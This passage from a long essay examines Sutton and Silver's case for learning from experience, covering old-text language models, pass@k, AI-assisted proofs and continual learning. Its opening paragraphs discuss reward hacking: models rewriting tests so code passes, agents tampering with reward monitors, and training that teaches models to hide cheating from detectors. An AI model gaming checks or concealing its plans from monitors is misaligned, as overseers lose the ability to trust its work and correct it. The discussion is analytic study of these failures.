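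The case gives less support to Patel, who called winning gold and building working applications "ground truth" examinations. A test suite shows only whether a program passes the tests, and a model can write one that passes without working as the customer wanted. The training supplied a goal and accurate feedback on it, but the goal was slightly different from the one its designers intended.

Learning from the world instead of from text wouldn't remove this problem. An agent that gets its reward from a patient's heart-rate monitor has an incentive to tamper with the monitor. AlphaZero had no such incentive in Go because it could earn its reward only by winning under the rules. Silver and Sutton's proposal to let users' satisfaction correct the reward over time would catch only the tricks that users notice.

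Punishing the cheating that developers detect has a similar weakness. Suppose that in the example a monitor catches one of the two attempts that changed the tests and sets its reward to 0. Only one attempt in eight now succeeds, so its advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.65, and training reinforces the undetected cheating more strongly. METR worries about something like this happening over successive rounds of training. It took some comfort from how easy Sol's misconduct was to see, and from OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since such training would reward it for concealing its plans. If a future model showed much less cheating, METR would want to know whether it had stopped cheating or had only become better at hiding it.

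## Can training that starts from human text go beyond what humans know?

If a language model learns only what people would say, it should not be able to go beyond what people know. More text would fill gaps in its knowledge, and reinforcement learning would make it more reliable, but neither would lead it to a theorem or a law of nature that nobody had written down.

Silver and Sutton support this prediction with their thought experiment about earlier centuries. One agent explains a physical problem by spirits, another trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago would explain it by religion, and one trained on the ideas of 50 years ago would use quantum mechanics. Without experiments, they argue, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Patel, putting Sutton's case for him, wrote that a model trained on data from 1900 couldn't come up with relativity. Popular Science's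 *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a passage by the writer Adam Mastroianni in which an AI in ancient Greece explains that you can't land on the moon because the moon is a god.

Relativity is an awkward example for Silver and Sutton, because Einstein didn't reach it by running experiments. He worked from other people's published measurements and equations, which a language model could also read. But he did need observations to show that he was right. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts how general relativity, his theory of gravity, accounted for a known discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit without being adjusted to fit. In 1919 astronomers used an eclipse to check a new prediction, that starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. A language model might be able to think of such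 a theory without being able to find out whether it is true.

### Models trained only on old text

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed actually running the thought experiment. His test, described in El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), is to train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis expects a system to pass within a decade.

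张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises an article in *Nature* about the first attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the observations that led to modern physics. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of 1905. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, an important step towards general relativity. The model usually failed, producing phrases that sounded like old physics books without connecting the observations. Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because only a reader who already knew about light quanta could pick it out from the bad ones.

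Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) built a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion weights and trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models trained on such old text could learn something it didn't contain, the programming language Python. They put a few Python functions in the input and gave each model 100 tries at writing each new one. Models trained on the web did far better. The old-text models' correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie went slightly beyond what people knew in 1930. It was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing one character, a plus sign to a minus.

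These failures are weak evidence of a ceiling, because the models do poorly at nearly everything. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with other models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Most have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Score |
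|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

A model that scores barely above chance on school science wouldn't discover general relativity even if training on human text set no limit. Models trained on old text aren't especially accurate about their own period either. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports a knowledge score of 22.6 for talkie's chat version and 94.4 for Kimi K3, a current model.

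A success would also be hard to trust, because scanned books and newspapers sometimes have wrong dates or modern introductions, and filters miss some of these. Levine and colleagues admit that talkie can name the president in 1936 and can say that Germany was divided after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues filtered more strictly, and in later training they allowed only replies made of words from the old source plus a short list of words such as "the". They still don't claim to have removed all the later information.

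More text would make the models stronger, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody would expect the original ChatGPT to find a new theory of gravity, so Hassabis's test will probably stay inconclusive until developers can get much more out of the same amount of text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws instead, which would also rule out leaks. Vafa and colleagues used simulated solar systems, which are worlds of this kind, and their model predicted orbits without finding the law behind them.

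A small model trained on Classical Chinese best illustrates the echo chamber. According to *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), it explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin by the rules for ritual jade. Its explanations were grammatically perfect but nonsensical. But an invention's name gives very little information about how the invention works, so a Qing scholar would have had to guess too.

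### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail Hassabis's test however large they get. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. In his view, a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but it could not have come up with those assumptions itself.

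His reason is that a program learns from its errors, and in 1911 there were hardly any errors to learn from. Newton's theory agreed with nearly every measurement. The exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by a hidden planet they named Vulcan. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* concludes that a program that only reduces its errors would have added a planet too, since that is a much smaller change than rethinking space and time. Einstein instead imagined falling freely and realised that he wouldn't notice gravity.

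This argument counts against Sutton's view as much as against language models. An agent that learned from its own observations in 1911 would have had the same tiny discrepancy, and no reward for preferring curved space to an extra planet. Zahavy proposes a model that can simulate physical situations, as Einstein did in his head. He may be right, but he argues from one case and offers no experiment. Most discoveries also need much smaller jumps than Einstein's.

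### Pass@k

Before asking whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond human knowledge, we can ask whether it takes a model beyond what its own base model could already do. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

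Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one on 30% of tries and the hard one on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one on 90% of tries and never solves the hard one.

| Tries per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

For a user who wants one answer, the trained model is nearly three times as good. With enough tries, though, the base model can solve a problem that the trained model can't. Training could easily cause this. If the program compares eight attempts at a time, all eight will fail on the hard problem 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, updates from the easy problem keep changing the weights and may remove the rare idea the hard problem needed.

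Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in practice. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better when each model had one try. As the number of tries reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

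They also found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve. This fits poorly with Sutton's view, because imitation, rather than trial and error, added something new.

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. An answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found correct reasoning there. They also saw the same pattern on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

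NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argued that most such training had been too short and too narrow. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles, science and instructions as well as mathematics and code. They limited how far it could drift from an earlier version of itself, and occasionally replaced that version with a newer one. On some puzzles, the original model failed every try while the trained one succeeded reliably. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some of the mathematics tests, where the original model was already strong, the trained model's advantage still shrank as the number of tries grew.

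The two results are compatible. The NVIDIA model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a plain base model. Some of the puzzles may also have been unfamiliar mostly in their format. And zero successes in 256 tries don't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will fail all 256 about 97% of the time.

For long tasks, I think the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less than it seems. In the earlier task with 20 steps, choosing at random almost never succeeds, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 82% of its tries. The training added no new kind of step, but the model can now complete a task that it would almost never have completed before.

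### Proofs and programs

AlphaProof used this kind of training on a much larger scale. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the reward for a proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It produced about a thousand proofs for each human proof it started with. At the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. Silver and Sutton report that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. AlphaProof showed that a system can go beyond its human examples, but the people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers, so it didn't show that a system can go beyond human knowledge.

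AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, went beyond what humans knew. The user supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Language models suggest changes, the second program scores the results, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples to improve. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. Using one fewer matters because large tables can be divided into small ones, so the reduction repeats many times. The language models' weights didn't change during the search, so everything the system learned was in its collection of programs.

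In 2026 language models began to settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The model came up with the main idea, and professional mathematicians then verified it. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT researcher who also worked on the solar system experiments, called this real conceptual progress. In his view the AI introduced some small abstractions of its own rather than just searching through possibilities, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

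OpenAI made a much larger claim in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so those are best treated as claims until somebody has checked them. Even when a proof is in Lean, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one.

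### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most important result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award.

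Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Eight days earlier, Torres recounts, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed what people should ask about such a proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Volunteers went through these questions in a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint announcement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which certified both the formal statement and the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's library of established mathematics.) They used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

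Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked all 175,187 files. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and include a more general version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the announcement because it was listing its shares that week, but none of these checks requires trusting the company.

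In early December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided what to do about the prize it offers for a proof, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was excited by the result but slightly dissatisfied, and noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

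According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, choosing which approaches to pursue while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he doesn't yet understand everything in the proof. We can't tell what Claude would have achieved without his expert judgement. But the proof was not in any document, and Alpöge could not have written it from his own knowledge. The prediction that a system trained on human text can't go beyond what humans know is therefore false for mathematics.

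### The text or the checker?

These results could mean that starting from human text doesn't limit what a model can learn, or that the success came from the checker. On the second view, Lean supplied the ground truth that Sutton always said was necessary, and the text was incidental.

A checker can only accept or reject what somebody gives it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten legal moves at each, only one of which is correct. A checker that tested a million sequences per second would need about three million years to test all 10²⁰ possibilities. A model that has learned from human proofs and picks the correct move 80% of the time will produce a correct proof about once in 87 tries. Without the checker, however, there would be no way to tell which of those 87 plausible proofs is correct.

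*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats this trade-off mathematically. It defines a discovery as a true statement that the training data doesn't contain. Under the assumptions of an earlier theory of why models make things up, a model gives practically no probability to such statements, so the paper adds a "frontier" of conjectures that the data makes more plausible than noise but doesn't settle. A model can make discoveries only by stating frontier conjectures, which means it will also produce falsehoods, and the paper bounds the ratio of the two. If one frontier conjecture in 50 is true and the model can't tell which, each discovery comes with 49 errors. Better training on text can improve the ratio, while a checker leaves it unchanged but makes the errors easy to discard.

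AlphaEvolve's developers tested the contributions of the models' knowledge and the feedback separately. The results got worse when they replaced the stronger language model with a small one, and also when the system couldn't build on its earlier high-scoring programs, so both contributions mattered.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also depended heavily on what people had written. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An agent that started from nothing would have had to invent all of that first. But people needed the checker to know that the proof is right, since nobody could have read 17 million lines. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, also claimed to prove the hypothesis. It was written in ordinary mathematical prose, and within hours readers using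 AI models reported problems in it.

Price's Erdős problem is the best evidence against attributing such results entirely to the checker, because mathematicians checked ChatGPT's idea only after the model had produced it. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems had probably helped make the model good at mathematics, but no checker guided it towards this idea.

The results fit Sutton's 2001 principle that a system needs to verify its own knowledge. They don't refute Sutton and Silver's doubts about imitation "in isolation", because none of these systems relied on imitation alone.

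### Outside mathematics

Nearly all of these discoveries are in mathematics or programming. AlphaEvolve is a partial exception, because it also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and Google measured the savings in actual use. Even there, the developers could test each suggestion in a simulator first.

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for the most important question about a theory, which is whether it describes our universe. Science 2.0, whose author is a theoretical physicist paid to help train AI models, points out that people already have several consistent theories of quantum gravity but no observation to decide between them. A model could write another theory, perhaps a better one, and a checker could confirm that its mathematics is sound, but neither would show that the theory is true of our universe.

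Deciding what the problem is may be a bigger obstacle for AI than solving a hard one. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 contained a physics error by the model. One model's score on a test called CritPt rose from about 32% to 94.4% on the 54 problems that remained, although that figure counts a problem as solved if any of four tries is right. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He is less sure about the earlier stage, when a physicist meets something confusing and has to decide what the problem is.

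Testing wrong guesses also takes far more resources outside mathematics. If one new drug in 50 works, and each trial needs 320 patients, as in the earlier example, a discovery takes about 16,000 patients on average. Lean could reject 49 bad proofs with almost no resources. The fewer resources an experiment needs, the closer it comes to Lean, which is why Logan Wright, also at Yale, wants laboratories in which a machine controls every input and output. In one of his team's experiments, Claude chooses the shape of laser pulses, fires them at a rubidium atom and collects the data. It can do a week of human work in a night. The atom's response doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it, so the experiment is much closer to Silver and Sutton's idea of experience than a mathematics problem is. People still chose the atom, the laser and the question, though.

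## Can a model in use be surprised and learn from it?

If Claude spends a night firing laser pulses at a rubidium atom and the atom does something Claude didn't expect, Claude's weights don't change. Sutton's claim about surprise applies to any model in use, however developers trained it. Training by reward before release doesn't answer the claim, because that training has also finished. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Patel presents the claim as central to Sutton's case, which is that language models can't learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture however large the models get.

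### A surprise of 2.30 nats

Surprise has an exact measure. It is the loss from pretraining, applied to an event instead of a writer's next word:

surprise = −ln p(what occurred)

Suppose an assistant gives a 90% probability to a user wanting a summary as a list and 10% to the user wanting a table. The surprise is 0.11 nats if the user asks for a list and 2.30 nats if the user asks for a table. A large surprise doesn't prove that the assistant made a mistake. If nine strangers in ten want lists, 90% is the best estimate for a stranger, even though one in ten will ask for a table. We can tell whether the assistant learned from the request by checking what it predicts for this user's next one.

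Suppose that some users ask for a list 95% of the time and the rest ask for a table 95% of the time. Users who prefer lists outnumber those who prefer tables by 17 to 1, which gives the overall rate of 90% for lists. A user who prefers tables is 19 times as likely to ask for one as a user who prefers lists. After one request for a table, the odds are therefore 19 to 17 that this user prefers tables, and the model should raise its probability that the next request is also for a table from 10% to 52.5%.

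| Request for a table | Probability beforehand, all in one conversation | Surprise | Surprise if each request starts a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Second | 52.5% | 0.64 | 2.30 |
| Third | 91% | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| Fourth | 95% | 0.05 | 2.30 |

The surprise stops falling at about 0.05 nats, because even a user who likes tables sometimes asks for a list. Over the four requests, the surprise adds up to 3.1 nats in one conversation and 9.2 nats in four separate conversations.

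A language model can approximate this calculation without changing its weights. Pretraining rewards it for working out from the start of a document what kind of writer produced it, as the network trained on Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia did, and a user's earlier requests are also the start of a document. Patel thinks in-context learning emerged this way, from the incentive to make good use of long sequences. Sutton told him that language models "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened", which is wrong within a conversation but right about the next one if nothing carries over, since the assistant then starts again at 90% for a list.

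### Does learning have to change the weights?

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers on the 2026 podcast, asked Sutton whether assistants already learn, since they keep memories about her and adapt to what she types. He replied that "their weights never change". Javed gave Sequoia Capital a more careful answer, saying that new text changes the model's state and that the model has already learned what to predict when the state is different. On this view, the jump from 10% to 52.5% isn't learning, because the assistant had already learned about both kinds of user and the request only indicated which kind this one probably was.

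Javed's best example of what he wants instead is how some people recover from losing proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because walking depended on it, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain reorganises itself after something that had been true for 20 years stops being true. An assistant that has descriptions of only two kinds of user can't reorganise itself in this way. If somebody wants tables on weekdays and lists at weekends, the calculation above will keep switching between two wrong descriptions.

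But this limit applies to the calculation, not to fixed weights in general. A computer's processor stays the same while it runs a program that learns, because the program keeps what it learns in memory. Silver and Sutton point out that a language model can in principle do the same, because it can carry out any algorithm by adding tokens to its own input and reading them back. Their footnote defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to allow adaptation "by any means", and by that definition the assistant that moved from 10% to 52.5% had learned from experience.

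Karpathy thinks Sutton never fully responded to Patel on this point. He counts both in-context learning and written memory as adaptation during use. His example of written memory is the CLAUDE.md files that coding agents read when they start work, which store what the system has learned as text instead of in its weights. The assistant could write in such a file that this user asked for a table, and read the note the next day.

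The three places for storing a lesson behave differently. In the table, the weights are assumed to change by one small gradient descent step after the first surprise, using the ball-dropper's step size of 0.1.

| Where the lesson is stored | Probability of a table at the next request | In a new conversation | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 52.5% | Back to 10% | Unaffected |
| A written note | 52.5%, if the note is accurate | Kept, if the system reads the note | Unaffected |
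| The weights | 11.7% | Kept | Affected, if they share the model |

At that rate, it would take 16 requests for tables in a row to raise the probability above 50%. Changing the weights is the slowest of the three, but the lesson remains without anybody storing or looking up a note. If continual learning means learning that happens during use and lasts afterwards, keeping an accurate note qualifies. Sutton told Patel that in a continual learner, such information "just goes into the weights", but he gave no reason why it couldn't go somewhere else.

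A language model's weights can also change while it is in use. Gwern's *Dynamic Evaluation* describes a technique that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2010 for an older type of network. After each prediction, the program takes an extra step of gradient descent on the text that has just arrived. This is almost exactly the "updating on the surprise" that Patel described and Sutton denied, and it made the networks better at predicting English. So Sutton's claim about deployed models reflects how companies choose to run them, though they have reasons for that choice.

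### How far does adaptation in context go?

Patel and Karpathy argue from everyday use of language models and don't offer a measured learning curve. Some of the experiments described earlier are more informative because they changed a model's input while its weights stayed fixed.

The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to copy an expert used an existing procedure to discover a new connection, so it did more than recognise a familiar kind of user.

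AlphaEvolve's collection of scored programs shows that a memory outside the weights can accumulate discoveries over a long search. That memory was unusually reliable because a second program had tested every entry. An assistant that writes notes about a user rarely has a similar way to check them.

A note that overstates the evidence can be worse than no note. Suppose that after the first request for a table, the assistant writes "this user prefers tables" and from then on gives tables a probability of 95%. There is still a 47.5% chance that the user will ask for a list next time. The expected surprise at the next request is then 1.45 nats, compared with 1.26 if the assistant had ignored the first request and 0.69 if it had given tables a probability of 52.5%. To avoid this, the note would have to record how strong the evidence was, and the model reading it would have to take that into account.

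Learning a large new skill from the input alone seems much harder. Levine and colleagues trained models only on old text, and these models learned very little Python from examples in their input. The models were weak, so a current one might do better, but this is one of the few tests where we can be sure the skill wasn't already in the weights.

Longer inputs haven't removed the difficulty. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, models that can take in whole books or the code of several programs still repeat their mistakes, and users still have to paste earlier material back in, whereas a clever colleague would pick up on the pattern. *Reimagining LLM Memory* proposes training the model on its input while it runs, a modern relative of the 2010 technique. NVIDIA is promoting an alternative, but many people who use these systems for work will recognise the complaint.

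Notes also take up room in the model's input. If an assistant can read 200,000 tokens at once and writes a 500-token note after every session, the notes alone will fill its input after 400 sessions, or 16 weeks at five sessions per working day. It then has to summarise the notes, discard some or search them. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to write useful memories and understand them later, with a penalty for length so that the notes don't outgrow the input. The essay warns that this could produce notes too dense for people to read easily. Its author had not tested this training.

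Patel suggests going further and giving the model a tool for training itself. Reinforcement learning would reward it for choosing good material to train on, so that it could solve problems too big for its input. He wouldn't be surprised if something like this came close to continual learning, but he says he is agnostic about how well it would work and isn't an AI researcher.

### The big world hypothesis

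The big world hypothesis is Sutton and Javed's answer to developers who might argue that a model with enough training would have little left to learn. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents, each as complicated as the agent itself. The idea had circulated in Alberta for years before they published it in a short paper in 2024.

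The summary of Javed's talk in the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) states the hypothesis more exactly. For many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which is too small to represent the best policy or value function even with infinite data. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that a small agent must choose well what to take in, keep and throw out.

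Other researchers had started from the same premise for different reasons. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of intelligent agents, observes that an agent larger than its environment could model it exactly and think through every possible action. An agent inside its environment can't do this, because an exact model would have to include the agent itself in full detail.

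A very small agent shows why size matters. Suppose it can store only one number, its probability that a user wants a table. In the morning it serves accountants, who want tables 90% of the time, and in the afternoon it serves journalists, who want lists 90% of the time. If the number has to stay fixed, the best choice is 50%, which gives an average surprise of 0.69 nats. If the agent keeps learning, its surprise will be close to 0.33 nats, except for some bad guesses as it relearns the number after each switch. An agent that can store two numbers and tell which group it is serving has a surprise of 0.33 nats all day without relearning anything.

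Larger models can therefore do without some of the learning that smaller ones need. Sutton and Javed would answer that there is always a third office. That's true, but a model can also adjust to that office by reading what its first few visitors ask for. The hypothesis is a good argument that an agent has to adapt, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should do so by changing its weights.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tried to state the hypothesis mathematically. They put the agent inside an environment like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can carry out any computation, including an agent's. The agent occupies a finite patch of the grid, so the environment is bigger however much the agent grows.

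Lewandowski and colleagues then gave the agent an unusual aim called interactivity. Roughly, an agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable given its past experience. In practice, they measured how much smaller the agent's prediction errors were than those of a copy that had stopped learning. They proved that the agent's size limits its interactivity. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simplified networks that can compute only straight-line relationships sustained more of it as they got larger.

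The experiments suggest that standard networks are poor at learning indefinitely, which supports Sutton. The claim that an agent does badly if it stops learning supports him less, because it largely follows from the aim the agent is given. An agent scored on the benefit of continued learning will score nothing when it stops. An assistant that formats summaries has a different aim, and may lose little by stopping once it has learned its users' preferences. The paper's definition also requires only that the agent update some internal state. The paper compares that state to a network's weights, but a finite store of notes would fit the definition too.

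When Patel asked how a system could learn everything a new employee learns, Sutton applied the hypothesis to work. He said people become useful in a job because they encounter a particular part of the world, including what their colleagues like "as opposed to what average people like". This is the most convincing part of the case. The 90% in the format example was correct about average users, and more training on data from average users would only have confirmed that figure. Pretraining also cannot include the preferences of a client who signs a contract next month.

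### Synthetic data and simulators

If human text is finite, a company can generate more data with a program or another model. Huang suggested this to Sutton, who called it "just a big mistake" because of the hypothesis. A program that generates data is small, so the world it generates is small too, and it will leave out things like the wear in a robot's motors. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton used their conversation as an example, since he cared about what was going on in the interviewers' minds and nobody could generate data about that.

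Javed argued that synthetic data depends on people because somebody has to decide which data is good, and it is easy to write a program whose output would make a model worse. Huang suggested using the loss to decide. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. He described a drone that finds its way by echoes, as bats do. To train it on synthetic data, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

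Sutton's complaint that synthetic data "won't be correct" also applies to the transition models he wants agents to learn. Every transition model is incorrect in some way, but an approximate one can still be useful for practice. DreamerV3 trained its policy on sequences that its own transition model had predicted, which are synthetic data in the ordinary sense. Javed accepts this kind of training. He told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves", because an agent can correct its own simulator when a prediction fails, while a simulator that engineers built stays wrong until they notice the error.

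Huang offered driving as a counterexample. As she understood it, the newest self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads, and this has worked very well. Javed didn't dispute this, but answered that large teams of engineers must have built the simulators, found unacceptably large differences from real roads, and fixed them over several rounds. There was feedback from the world, but it came through people. He asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which a company can hire such a team. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car actually drives.

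Neither side offered figures, and Javed's reply changes the objection from whether simulation works to how much work it takes. For cars, the work is probably worthwhile. If a simulator costs $100 million and trains the software for 100,000 cars, it adds $1,000 to each, and a car that learned about pedestrians by trial and error would be unacceptable. But nobody will build a simulator of an office of 20 people with its own habits, so an assistant has to learn those habits by working there.

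Cursor, which makes a code editor, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 when it described how it trains its coding agent, Composer. It found the computer much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. A model of the user introduces its own errors, so Cursor also trains Composer on its work for real users and produces a new version about every five hours.

### Learning from everyone at once

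Cursor had already done this with a smaller model called Tab, which guesses a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor uses the acceptances and rejections as rewards, and that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

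0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to keep quiet when the programmer will probably say no. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and wait for people to use it. A full cycle takes between an hour and a half and two hours, during which some 25 to 33 million requests arrive.

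By Cursor's own figures, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose that programmers used to accept 30 out of 100 suggestions. They would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject only 49 instead of 70. On those figures, Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Tab is a language model whose weights change through use, with users' responses to its actions determining the reward. Javed told Sequoia Capital that both Tab and Composer are examples of continual learning. They are a significant exception to Sutton's claim that the weights never change. But the feedback is only partly grounded in what the code does. A programmer usually accepts a suggestion before running the code, so the reward reflects whether the edit looked right.

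Javed objects that the update combines everyone's feedback. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without having "to fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Someone who gets 400 suggestions a day supplies one in a million of the responses. If that person likes tables and most others like lists, the shared weights will favour lists.

Huang suggested keeping common skills in the weights and personal details in the context. This is better than Javed allowed, because training on many users can also teach a model to infer what each one wants. Tab takes the programmer's code as input and can learn from users' responses that people with a certain style tend to reject long suggestions. Javed agreed that some information can stay in the context, but insisted that the weights must also be able to change, as they presumably do when a person learns to walk by sight.

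The obvious solution is to give every user a copy of the model and update it after each response. One difficulty is storage. A model the size of DeepSeek's, with 671 billion weights at two bytes each, takes up 1.3 terabytes, whereas a page of notes takes up a few kilobytes. Storing only each user's changes to the weights would take much less space. Combining what the copies learn is another problem. Sutton told Patel that digital agents could send copies of themselves to study different things and report back, but warned that such a report could change or even destroy an agent that absorbed it directly into its mind.

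The more immediate obstacle is forgetting. Javed said that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it had already learned. Suppose that one weight sets the probability of a table for every user. Raising that weight until the probability reaches 50% for this user also raises it to 50% for everyone else. For users who want lists 90% of the time, the average surprise then rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. A private copy of the model would protect those other users, but not the owner's other tasks, because the weights that affect tables may also contribute to grammar and arithmetic.

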